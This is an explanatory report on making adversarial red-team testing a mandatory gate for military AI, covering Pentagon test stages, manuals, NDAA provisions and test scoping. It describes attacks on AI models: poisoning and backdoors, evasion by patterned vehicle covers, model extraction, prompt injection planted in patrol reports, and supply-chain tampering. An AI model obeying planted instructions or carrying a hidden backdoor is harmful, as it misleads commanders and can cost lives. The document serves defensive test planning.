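# Adversarial security testing as a mandatory gate in the test and evaluation of military AI

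## Military testing, attacks on AI, and what a gate is

Armed forces put a system through test and evaluation before they field it. Engineers check that it meets its specification, troops try to carry out a mission with it, and a red team, an authorised group that plays the attacker, tries to make it fail. The red team's work is called adversarial security testing. When the system is an AI, the red team also tries to make it leak information or obey the wrong party. If this testing became a mandatory gate, no military AI model could go forward without it.

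Most public documents on the subject come from the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War.

Suppose an army buys a surveillance drone with an onboard vision model that marks vehicles in camera images. A language model on the ground combines those detections with patrol reports and messages from other units, and writes a half-page summary for a commander. The drone is unarmed, but the commander may order a strike or reroute a convoy based on the summary. Real systems already come close to this. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

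The drone has two AI models but is one AI-enabled system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live fire testing of AI, defines an AI model as a component that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, and an AI-enabled system as anything that operates in whole or in part using AI. Here the system includes the camera, the radio link, the ground station and the analyst who watches the screen. A model can fail without the system failing, and the system can fail even when the model tests well. If the vision model misses a truck and the analyst spots it on the video, the mission suffers little, but a model with an excellent score can still miss the one column that mattered to the mission. Engineers may also compress a model to fit the aircraft's computer, so the version that flies differs from the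 one the developers scored.

### The stages of testing

The contractor building the drone first tests its own parts and software, largely to find faults while they are cheap to fix. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which governs cyber testing during development, requires government staff to at least observe any of these tests that concern cyber attack. When the product is delivered, a government team runs acceptance tests and recommends either accepting it or returning it for repair, and the programme manager decides.

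In developmental testing, the government itself looks for faults in a system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers practice in the Department of the Air Force, describes this as checking the system against its technical specifications and contract. For the drone, that would mean measuring endurance, image quality, and the share of vehicles the vision model finds in prepared images. The results guide engineering changes and then the decision to start production. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* sets out the standard path for large programmes, in which developmental testing comes before a decision point called Milestone C and low-rate production comes after it.

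Operational testing assesses whether a unit can do its job with the equipment. Each service has an operational test agency that runs these tests with trained operators, production-standard equipment and realistic threats. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) bars the contractor's employees from taking part, except in roles they would fill on a real deployment, so a company engineer cannot adjust the settings for the analyst. The results inform the decision to produce the equipment at full rate or field it widely. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which sits above the agencies, analyses the data independently and reports on programmes on an oversight list.

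Survivability testing, a part of live fire testing, examines whether the system can still carry out its mission under enemy action. The Pentagon counts cyber and electromagnetic attacks among the threats, along with shells and missiles. Live fire test organisations measure how easily an attack reaches the system, what it breaks, and how quickly the crew can resume the mission. They start with components and work up to the complete, combat-loaded system. Their findings inform the same production and fielding decisions as those from operational testing.

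The authorization to operate is a decision, informed by tests, in which a security official called the authorizing official accepts the risk of letting a system run on military networks. The services must conduct cyber developmental tests before every such decision, and the programme manager must give the official all current results. The system has to complete this assessment before the final readiness review for operational testing, so the official normally decides before the main operational test begins. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, said that people often treated the authorization as an endpoint. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the Pentagon had announced a replacement for the underlying process, the Risk Management Framework.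 The replacement puts more weight on continuous monitoring, though the Department of War's manual of February 2026 still refers to the old framework.

In the traditional Air Force sequence, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to the field. The National Academies committee thought this clear separation of stages had worked well for aircraft for 70 years but did not suit AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change.

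### Why a learned model fails differently

Programmers write conventional software rule by rule, so when it gives a wrong answer, someone can trace the answer to a line of code, change the line and repeat the test. Some AI is written this way, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats it as ordinary software. A machine-learning model instead learns its rules from examples. Developers show the drone's vision model many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until errors become rare. Such a model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a language model billions, and a tester could interpret few of them. Training again on the same data may produce a different model.

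Tests of physical equipment rely on performance changing smoothly between test conditions. If an aircraft handles well at 10,000 feet and at 20,000, it very probably handles well at 15,000, and engineers know from physics where the exceptions are, such as near the speed of sound. No such theory exists for learned models. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a tiny change in input can flip the output, and that failures may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges. Standard statistical test designs estimate behaviour between the tested points, so they tend to overestimate how predictable a model is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next input.

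Developers usually report a model's average accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they kept out of training. Let *f* be the vision model, *x* an image and *y* the right answer. The held-out error rate estimates how often *f(x)* differs from *y* when the images come from the same source as the test images. An opponent can choose from a set of altered versions of each scene, *A(x)*, and succeeds if any version *x′* in that set makes *f(x′)* differ from *y*. Because the set includes the unaltered scene, the error rate under attack can never be lower than the ordinary one, but the held-out score places no limit on how much higher it can be.

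Suppose the vision model is right on 98 percent of 10,000 held-out images but ignores any vehicle bearing a certain pattern, which appears by chance in one image in a million. The test set has only about a 1 in 100 chance of containing such an image, and the flaw would have almost no effect on the score. An enemy who learns of the pattern can paint it on every truck to hide them from the model.

Under the Pentagon's 2024 manual on AI testing, operational and live fire testers keep an independent set of examples, including unfamiliar conditions, that the developers never see. Hiding the data stops developers from tuning the model to the test. Unfamiliar conditions matter because, as the National Academies committee put it, a deployed model is certain to meet situations absent from its training data. But the set is fixed in advance, and an enemy can study the model and pick an input that is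 not in it. A given model might make only slightly more errors under attack than in ordinary use, but only an attack test can measure the difference.

### Five classes of attack

Attackers can reach a model at several points in its life. The classes below differ mainly in what the attacker has to touch.

| Attack class | What the attacker touches | When | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Training data | Before or during training | The model learns an error, or hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off |
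| Evasion | The input, or the scene a sensor sees | In use | The trained model gets that input wrong |
| Model extraction | The query interface | In use, over many queries | The attacker gains a copy of the model or learns about its training data |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | In use | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
| Supply-chain compromise | A pre-trained component: a model, adapter, dataset or library made elsewhere | Before the component reaches the programme | The flaw arrives inside the finished system |

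An enemy might attack the drone by slipping doctored pictures into the image collection that the developers use, or by draping a patterned cover over a truck. With enough access to the vision model, he could query it until he had a working copy, then practice attacks on the copy. He could also tamper with the general-purpose vision model that the contractor downloaded as a starting point. Or he could plant a sentence in a message from a compromised unit, which the language model might treat as an order.

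The classes of attack overlap. A component from a supplier may contain a backdoor, and attackers often use a stolen copy of a model to improve evasion. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on AI testing lists data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation" (querying the system), but it excludes generative AI and so does not cover prompt injection.

Evasion, extraction and prompt injection happen in use, so a red team can try them on the finished drone. Poisoning and supply-chain tampering happen before a government team takes delivery. Testers who receive only the drone will have trouble finding either, because they would have to stumble on the trigger. They also need the training data and a record of where each component came from. The ordinary security checks behind an authorization to operate do not solve this problem. For example, a scan for known software vulnerabilities will not detect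 that a vision model has learned to ignore trucks with a white stripe.

### Three strengths of gate

A gate is a point that a programme cannot pass until specified evidence exists or a named official accepts the risk. People who call for mandatory security testing may be asking for any of three very different things.

The weakest kind of gate is a must-test gate, which requires only that the test take place. A must-report gate also requires that the result reach the person who makes the decision. A must-pass gate further requires that the result meet a threshold.

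Suppose the red team's patterned covers hide trucks from the drone's vision model in 40 percent of attempts. Under a must-test gate, the programme records the figure and continues. Under a must-report gate, the general who approves fielding must see the figure, but he may field the drone anyway. Under a must-pass gate with a ceiling of, say, 10 percent, the drone goes back to the developers unless a named official accepts the risk in writing.

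American rules already contain all three kinds of gate, mostly for matters other than AI. Programmes must run cyber tests before each authorization decision, which is a must-test gate, and the programme manager must pass on the results, which makes it a must-report gate as well. The best-known must-report gate applies to full-rate production. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has sent a report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. Even a damning report satisfies this condition. Interoperability, the ability to exchange data with other systems, has something closer to a must-pass gate, because a new capability needs an interoperability certificate before it reaches the field.

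A must-report gate is probably stronger than it sounds, since few officials will want to field a system over a written objection that Congress has read. But somebody independent has to write the objection. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, that the Director's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or because the Pentagon had cancelled them. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and staff told the auditors that they now covered more programmes, often outside their fields. The auditors identified a risk that shortfalls would go undocumented, but no confirmed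 case of this in a fielded system. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the office's two previous directors, urge the Pentagon to reinvest in its testers. They are defending their own institution, but they also know better than most which problems it used to catch.

Exemptions can also weaken a gate. The law requires live fire testing of a complete system, and a programme can skip it only if the Secretary of Defense certifies a waiver and tells Congress how testers will evaluate the system instead. Requirements based only on Pentagon policy have less protection. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including testing requirements, and directed the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.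 The board could waive a must-pass gate for AI that existed only in a manual, so such a gate might bind a programme less than a must-report gate that Congress had written into law.

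## What the rules already require

The Pentagon already requires adversarial security testing for military AI, but only for certain kinds of model. Most of the requirement is in the 2024 manual on AI testing and the 2026 manual on cyber testing, both of which officials can amend or waive. Between the two manuals, Congress ordered further rules on AI security in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces.

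### "Must", for some models

One line in the live fire section of the Department of Defense manual comes closest to a mandatory gate. It states that survivability testing of AI-enabled systems "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Testers must also consider vulnerabilities in the training data, the model and the sensors that an attacker could exploit.

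The line doesn't specify how many attacks to try, how skilled the attackers should be or what attack success rate is too high, so it is a must-test gate. For major programmes, decision-makers should also receive the result in the Director's report.

The glossary's definitions make the obligation looser than it appears. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques, which sounds more like an analyst's ordinary work than the theft of a model. Any ordinary query counts as interrogation, so a test team could meet both requirements by running a few queries. The glossary defines evasion much more broadly, as any deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it departs from its function or produces inaccurate results. Data poisoning rightly includes tampering with validation and test data as well as training data,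 because someone who can alter the test set can hide a flaw from the testers.

The "must" also applies only to the whole system. For the model by itself, the manual says testers "may" evaluate how it performs under adversarial attack. For the surveillance drone, the government would have to try to hide trucks from the complete aircraft in flight. Attacks on the vision model alone would be optional, though they are far cheaper to repeat thousands of times.

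Two limits on scope matter more than the wording. The first is that the line governs what goes into a survivability test, and the law requires such tests only for "covered systems." Office software that sorts supply requests will probably never undergo one. Whether an unarmed drone counts as a covered system could be disputed.

The manual's other limit is the kind of AI it covers. As issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other advanced types of AI". Its drafters focused on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) because test procedures were most mature there, and they promised an update once procedures for the other types caught up. The Pentagon adopted generative AI without waiting for those procedures. It opened GenAI.mil, a hub for generative AI, in December 2025, and according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO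 Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* it plans to add more models.

Even if the aircraft counts as a covered system, the exclusion limits the "must" to the vision model. The language model on the ground is exempt, although it writes the half page that the commander reads. Someone could argue that testers must still include it, since the manual requires them to evaluate how a model interacts with the other parts of the system. But that requirement would not oblige them to attack the language model.

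### "Consider", for every system

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) covers far more systems but has far fewer requirements specific to AI. It applies to systems ranging from early prototypes to equipment that has changed since entering service, and its applicability section does not exclude generative AI. In the cyber tests before each authorization decision, teams must assess new risks from software releases, new components and newly discovered attack techniques. If a vendor replaced a language model with its successor, teams would apparently have to repeat these tests.

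AI gets one entry in a table of things that might be open to attack. Planners should "consider" the poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. The supply-chain entry uses a stronger verb. Planners should "evaluate" software, software libraries, firmware and hardware to determine where they came from. The difference may only be drafting habit, as the entry on commercial cloud services also uses "consider", but it still affects what a programme has to do.

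The table feeds into a chain of planning steps. The programme manager charters a cyber working group, which uses the table to describe the system's attack surface, or every point where an attacker might get in. That description informs a mission-based risk assessment, a kind of wargame in which operators, engineers and people playing the attacker work out how an intrusion could harm the mission. The assessment ranks what is worth testing, and the test plan is based on that ranking. At the first or second step, the group might consider model extraction, judge that no enemy could query the drone's vision model often enough to copy it, and drop the subject. That judgement may well be right, but the group would satisfy the table even if it were wrong.

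A programme cannot easily drop an attack once it is in the test plan. Planners may not leave out a component because it has a known weakness or because they expect it to fail, and the test team must run every planned test on every planned system. These are good rules for preventing programmes from avoiding embarrassing results, and a gate for AI could adopt them unchanged. But they cover only the tests in the plan. The manual describes about two dozen types of test, from penetration testing to reverse engineering, and none is specific to AI. It calls for the working group to include AI experts "as appropriate".

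The cyber manual does not replace survivability or operational testing, so the drone's vision model could come under both manuals. The language model comes under only the second.

### What Congress ordered

The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days from 18 December 2025, so until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy has to address a list of threats:

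- model serialization attacks, in which malicious code sits in the file that stores a model and runs when someone loads it
- model tampering and data leakage
- prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its restrictions
- model extraction
- supply-chain attacks

This list is nearly the reverse of the 2024 manual's. It names prompt injection but not data poisoning or evasion, though the word "including" leaves room for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places data poisoning under section 1512, but it appears in section 1513 of the statute.

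Section 1512 requires the policy to contain "standards for governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring", but does not itself require adversarial testing before a model is fielded. The Pentagon could use those standards to make such testing mandatory before fielding, or it could require something much weaker. Congress also asked for a review of current practice, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. That report must identify gaps in existing protection and assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorization.

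*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for companies that develop, host or store AI for the Pentagon, covering data poisoning in the supply chain, tampering, and theft of models or data. The Pentagon must put the requirements into its procurement rules, scale them to the risk, and weigh them against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Protection for the most capable systems should resemble that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. These requirements mostly concern how a company guards what it has built, but a perfectly guarded vision model could still be fooled by a patterned cover.

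Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show that they meet cyber standards. The scheme's second phase would have brought in outside assessors from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon paused it on 13 July. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More Work Needed on CMMC* reports that a memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, while leaving the baseline security duties in place. The department cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and amounted to a check at one point in time.

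She has a point, and it applies to AI models at least as much as to company networks. The episode is also the closest recent precedent for the gate. Companies had to pass an outside assessment, the assessments were expensive, and a memo ended the requirement before its second phase began.

The third provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), deals with the models themselves. It required the Pentagon to set up a team for AI model assessment by 1 June 2026, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard assessment framework, including test procedures and security requirements, and the Pentagon must use it to assess all "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The section does not name any class of attack.

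The assessment also does not work as a gate before fielding. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, and systems still confined to research, development or testing are excluded. The mandatory assessment therefore applies only once a system is in use, when commanders may already have relied on it for a year or two. A system used only by one drone unit of 60 operators and analysts would be exempt, however much damage a bad summary could do. The team's second job, writing guidelines for evaluating models that the department is considering adopting, could matter more. Those guidelines could become a gate if the Pentagon made them binding.

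Several of these dates have passed. About three weeks before the end of August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still owed. *Binders won't stop bullets*, another opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that the mid-June date for a status update on section 1513 had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the update. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon has met a deadline, because it can send such papers to the committees without publishing them. But testers can't follow a policy they haven't seen, and a report to Congress doesn't bind them even if it arrives on time.

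### Speed, and who can grant exceptions

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent the Pentagon's leadership an AI strategy memorandum under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Lawfare quotes its instruction to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and Hegseth's promise that the Barrier Removal Board would go after "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities". That could include a mandatory testing gate, which slows things down by design. Lawfare expects that the assessment framework under section 1533 may focus less on safety than its text suggests.

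According to Lawfare, the Pentagon and Congress are closest to agreement on cybersecurity, because Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes capabilities "employed securely". If so, adversarial security testing has better prospects than most other kinds of AI testing, since even officials who want speed can see why an enemy should not be able to control a model.

Survivability testing of covered systems is required by statute, so the board cannot waive it, but only the 2024 manual lists the AI attacks that the testing must include. If the board waived that list, a programme could test its system against shells, jamming and network intrusion without ever attacking the AI, and apparently still comply with the law.

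For programmes on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves ordinary exceptions to the 2024 manual without the board. The 2025 staff cuts and the shorter list therefore weaken the gate, because the Director has fewer people to judge requests and fewer programmes have to make them. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 of the same act bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification.

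For the largest programmes on the developmental testing list, exceptions to the cyber manual go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who approved the manual. Since August 2025 he has also supervised the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, according to ExecutiveGov. That officer now leads the assessment team as well as an organisation that supports the Maven Smart System and is responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. The same officials therefore promote AI, assess it and can excuse programmes from part of its testing. This is not improper, and a short chain of command may get problems fixed sooner, but Congress gave operational testing a separate director to avoid that kind of overlap.

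The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The change followed an executive order that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", except in statutory documents. Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and security and acquisition rules do not change. The office's existing programmes continue, and the duties in section 1533 should too.

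A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, requires national security agencies in general terms to test their AI systems for security and reliability, among other things, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Test plans under the 2024 manual must satisfy that directive where it applies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance. Agencies are also under an equally recent presidential order to remove barriers to adoption.

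If Congress wanted a gate that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive, the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would be the natural place to put it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the act is one of the few bills that Congress regards as having to pass. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, contained both a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft is not binding, and provisions often change or vanish before the final act.

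### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets mandatory requirements for the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout a system's life, and it treats security as part of that assurance. In the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, NATO members agreed that the safety, security and robustness of military AI would be tested and assured within its intended uses. The strategy relies on NATO and national certification procedures to carry out this principle, so a member's own rules determine whether a red team tests the model.

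### Is prompt injection really missing?

On a first reading, both American manuals omit prompt injection. The 2026 manual's entry on AI does not mention it, although the manual came out two months after Congress named prompt injection in law.

The 2024 manual's definition of evasion is broad enough to cover a sentence planted in a patrol report, and its guidance for test planners includes allowing for hallucinations, a failure mostly associated with generative models. Such an attack falls outside the manual's scope only because the manual excludes generative AI. The Pentagon could remove that exclusion quickly, although writing a decent test procedure to go with the change would take longer.

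The 2026 manual has no such exclusion. Its AI entry mentions natural language processing and "other attacks", and one of its general test types covers the misuse of a system in unexpected ways. A language model that needs an authorization to operate must therefore go through cyber testing. A conscientious working group would include prompt injection in the plan, but another could test only the login page, the network connections and the server, and send the authorizing official a clean report even though the model follows instructions from any outsider who can get text into its input.

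A newer rule, an instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, applies directly to some generative AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes its terms. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI tools that were built to the requirements in the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide and that have formal cybersecurity approval. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a human must review any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. This is close to a must-pass gate, but it covers programmers' tools and not, for example, a language model that summarises patrol reports for a commander.

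The rules already give someone the authority to test a military language model for prompt injection, and in most cases an opportunity to do so, but they do not require anyone to run the test. The table shows what the rules allow and require for each class of attack.

| Attack class | 2024 manual (survivability testing) | 2026 manual (cyber developmental testing) | Fiscal 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
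| Data poisoning and backdoors | Must test for poisoning | Consider | Named in section 1513 |
| Evasion | Must test | Consider, as "altered analytics and other attacks" | Not named |
| Model extraction | Must test, under a loose definition | Consider | Named in section 1512 |
| Prompt injection | Not named; generative AI excluded | Not named; "other attacks" could cover it | Named in section 1512 |
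| Supply-chain compromise | Not in the list of attacks | Evaluate where software and hardware came from | Named in sections 1512 and 1513 |
| **Which systems** | AI-enabled systems that undergo survivability testing, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | All systems | AI that the Pentagon uses (1512); contractors' AI work (1513) |
| **Strength of gate** | Must-test; also must-report for major programmes | Must-test and must-report for cyber testing as a whole; no required attack on the AI | None in the text; it orders a policy and a framework |

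## Setting the scope: the assumed attacker, access and the test environment

The rules seldom specify which attacks a programme must run, so the cyber working group largely decides what an adversarial test covers. Its choices can largely determine the result. A red team that may only send photographs to the drone's vision model will probably rate the drone as safer than a team that has the model's parameters and can rearrange the trucks.

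### From attack surface to test plan

The Department of War lists six recurring planning activities for the group: advising on cyber requirements, reading current threat assessments, mapping the attack surface, helping identify critical functions, collecting earlier test results, and combining all of this in a mission-based cyber risk assessment.

To map the attack surface, the group needs design documents, supply-chain records and an account of how developers and operators work. It produces a diagram that connects missions and functions to components, communication paths and places where an insider could do harm. For the drone, the diagram should show the camera, the radio link and the ground station. It should also show the training images, the people who label them, the program that compresses the vision model, and every unit whose messages reach the language model. Network security specialists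 could easily miss these messages because they are used to treating a patrol report as content rather than a possible means of attack.

In the criticality analysis, the group and the system's security engineers break the mission into tasks, pick out the essential ones, and identify the hardware, software and data that support them. The drone's mission is to tell a commander where enemy vehicles are, so its essential tasks include spotting vehicles, sending the detections to the ground and summarising them accurately. The flight controls do not necessarily belong at the top of the list, even though losing them destroys the aircraft. A crash is obvious, but a commander may never notice that a fluent summary has left out a column of trucks.

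Both products go into the risk assessment, along with threat intelligence, known vulnerabilities, past test results, the incident response plan and a mission scenario. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one way to run the wargame, with three teams. An operational team tries to carry out the mission, an opposing team tries to stop it with cyber attacks, and a leadership team oversees the exercise. Afterwards, analysts rate each attack for likelihood and mission impact and plot it on a five-by-five risk matrix. They produce detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities, and recommendations for fixes and tests.

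In the drone's exercise, the opposing team might propose three attacks: hiding trucks under patterned covers, planting a false sentence in a patrol report, and copying the vision model by querying it. The operators might reply that the analyst would spot the trucks on video only if he happened to be watching. The engineers might reply that an enemy cannot query a model on an aircraft. The covers and the false sentence would then rank high and the copying low.

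The likelihood score is the weak point. Experienced people can estimate how hard it is to break into a radio network, but nobody in the group can tell without testing whether a given pattern will hide a truck from a given model. The group could run a few hundred quick attacks on the vision model before the exercise and bring the results. Reusing old scenarios may help less than it does for ordinary systems. For example, one library that the Department of War recommends requires users to label each attack with a technique from ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do on computer networks, which has no obvious entry for a patterned cover.

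According to the same guide, the exercise produces a representative set of attacks, not a complete one. The Department of War's 2026 cyber manual requires the assessment to "inform, and not limit" later testing, so a low score is a weak reason to drop an attack permanently.

The group then chooses attack paths, the steps an attacker takes to get from an entry point to the mission. Test plans have to account for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For the drone, the most likely is probably the patterned cover alone. In a more dangerous path, covers hide the column while a planted message reports the road empty, so the language model receives two sources that agree. The manual calls for testing such simultaneous attacks where applicable, and a team that tested each model separately would miss this one.

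Some attack paths begin with a step that testers can't or shouldn't carry out, such as taking over a real unit's radio. Testers can then play a "white card", which means they assume that step succeeded and test what follows. They have to report each white card, since a reader might otherwise think the red team had managed the break-in.

Finally, the system's owner and the test team agree on rules of engagement, based on the chosen paths and on safety and legal limits. The rules list which targets the team may and may not attack. The drone's red team might be allowed to cover trucks on the range, plant text in a copy of the message feed and query a copy of the vision model without limit, but not to touch the live message network or the flight controls. The test plan must also define how freely the team can move and adapt. This matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a team that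 must follow a script can't learn from a failed pattern to design a better one.

### How much the attacker knows

Security researchers distinguish three levels of access. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and often its training data and defences. He can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the pixels that matter most. In a black-box test, he can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box test covers everything in between, such as when the attacker knows which public model the contractor started from but not the final parameters.

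Neither Pentagon manual defines these levels, but the table top guide allows a shortened exercise to assume a highly capable adversary with expert knowledge of the system. SABER, a Pentagon research programme on attacking battlefield AI, gives its testers varying levels of access.

An attacker with more access can always ignore the extra information, so the best white-box attack succeeds at least as often as the best black-box one. A test therefore tends to understate the risk if the testers have less access than a capable state could obtain. A test with full access may overstate the risk, because the enemy might never get the model's parameters.

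A white-box or black-box test alone would give the commander a misleading number, because the expected attack success rate also depends on how likely the enemy is to have the model's parameters. Let *w* be the success rate with full (white-box) access, *b* the rate with black-box access, and *q* the probability that the enemy has the parameters. If those are the only two possible levels of access, the expected rate is *qw* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Suppose the red team hides trucks in 60 percent of white-box attempts and 5 percent of black-box attempts. The expected rate is then 10.5 percent if the enemy has a 1 in 10 chance of having the parameters, and 32.5 percent if the odds are even.

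The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. An enemy who steals the parameters once can use them against every drone that carries the same model, so the whole fleet's performance could collapse at once.

The right assumption about access differs between the drone's two models. The drone carries the vision model over enemy territory, where the enemy will sooner or later recover a wreck. Encryption and anti-tamper hardware may protect the model, but a planner should probably assume that a capable state will eventually read it. The language model runs on a server that the enemy may never reach, so grey-box access is a more reasonable starting point. The enemy may still know which commercial model it is and practise attacks on the public version.

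Where testers can get full access, they should usually begin with it, because they will find weaknesses faster. They can then repeat the attacks with less information to see which still work. If an attack works only with the exact parameters, protecting the parameters is a real defence. If it also works without them, the programme has to fix the model or change how people use it.

### What testers need from the supplier

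Testers can run white-box tests only if the supplier hands over the model, and they need the training data to search for poisoned images. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on AI testing therefore makes the programme manager responsible for giving operational and live fire testers access to training data and technical specifications. The programme manager must also provide the group that plans the tests with trained models and the legal rights to use them. The manual lists items that should go into contracts.

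| What testers need | What they can do with it | 2024 manual | 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Look for planted or mislabelled examples | Seek access | Not named |
| Architecture and trained parameters | Run white-box attacks | Seek access | Source code or reverse-engineering rights, "if applicable" |
| Training methods and settings | Retrain the model and compare | Seek access | Not named, though system design information is |
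| Developer's computing environment | Check who could have altered the data or model | Seek access | Physical access to facilities, development environments and cloud infrastructure |
| Laboratories and simulations | Repeat attacks without flying | Software emulations | Test laboratories, digital twins and models |
| Repairs | Confirm that a fix works | Not named | Contractor's duty to fix flaws if the government rejects the system |

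The lists complement each other well for the drone's vision model but not for the language model, because the 2024 manual excludes generative AI. The 2026 manual still gives testers a basis for asking to see the supplier's buildings and servers, but its contract clauses do not mention trained parameters or training data.

The programme manager must charter the working group before the first request for proposals or any contractual commitment, so that the group can include these rights in the competition. Once the contract is signed, the supplier can refuse them or set its own price. Suppliers reasonably worry that every extra copy of a model is another copy that someone could steal. Letting the testers work on the supplier's premises would partly address this concern.

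### When the government does not hold the weights

The hard case is a commercial language model that the vendor runs on its own servers. The model's weights (its trained parameters) are the vendor's most valuable property, and the government may have only an interface for sending text and receiving answers.

The 2026 manual still requires programmes that buy commercial information technology as a service to run cyber developmental tests. For cloud services, programmes also need to understand from the contract who is responsible for testing what. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, named testing in commercial clouds as a challenge in an annual report.

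Testers who can reach the model only through an interface can still plant instructions in thousands of patrol reports and count how often the model follows them, repeat each attempt to see how much the answers vary, and try to draw out confidential text. Even when the model is a black box, they have full access to everything the government built around it, which contains many of the most useful defences. For the drone, that includes the code that assembles the reports, the model's permissions on the network, and the screen on which the analyst checks the summary.

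Testers who can only query a model through the vendor's server cannot inspect its training data, search its weights for a backdoor, or directly calculate the most damaging input. If an attack fails, they may not know whether the model resisted it or a filter on the server blocked it, and the vendor could change that filter the next day. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even ten thousand failed attacks would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers never tried.

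A programme can narrow the gap in several ways:

- The vendor's security staff can run white-box tests while government testers watch.
- A cleared third party can test the weights on the vendor's premises.
- Testers can develop attacks on a similar model with public weights and try them on the commercial one.
- The contract can fix the model version and require notice of any change.

The last is probably the best value, because without it nobody knows how long a test result remains valid. It is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. A month is enough to rerun an automated set of attacks, but hardly enough to negotiate access to the weights and plan a new campaign.

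### Who may attack the model

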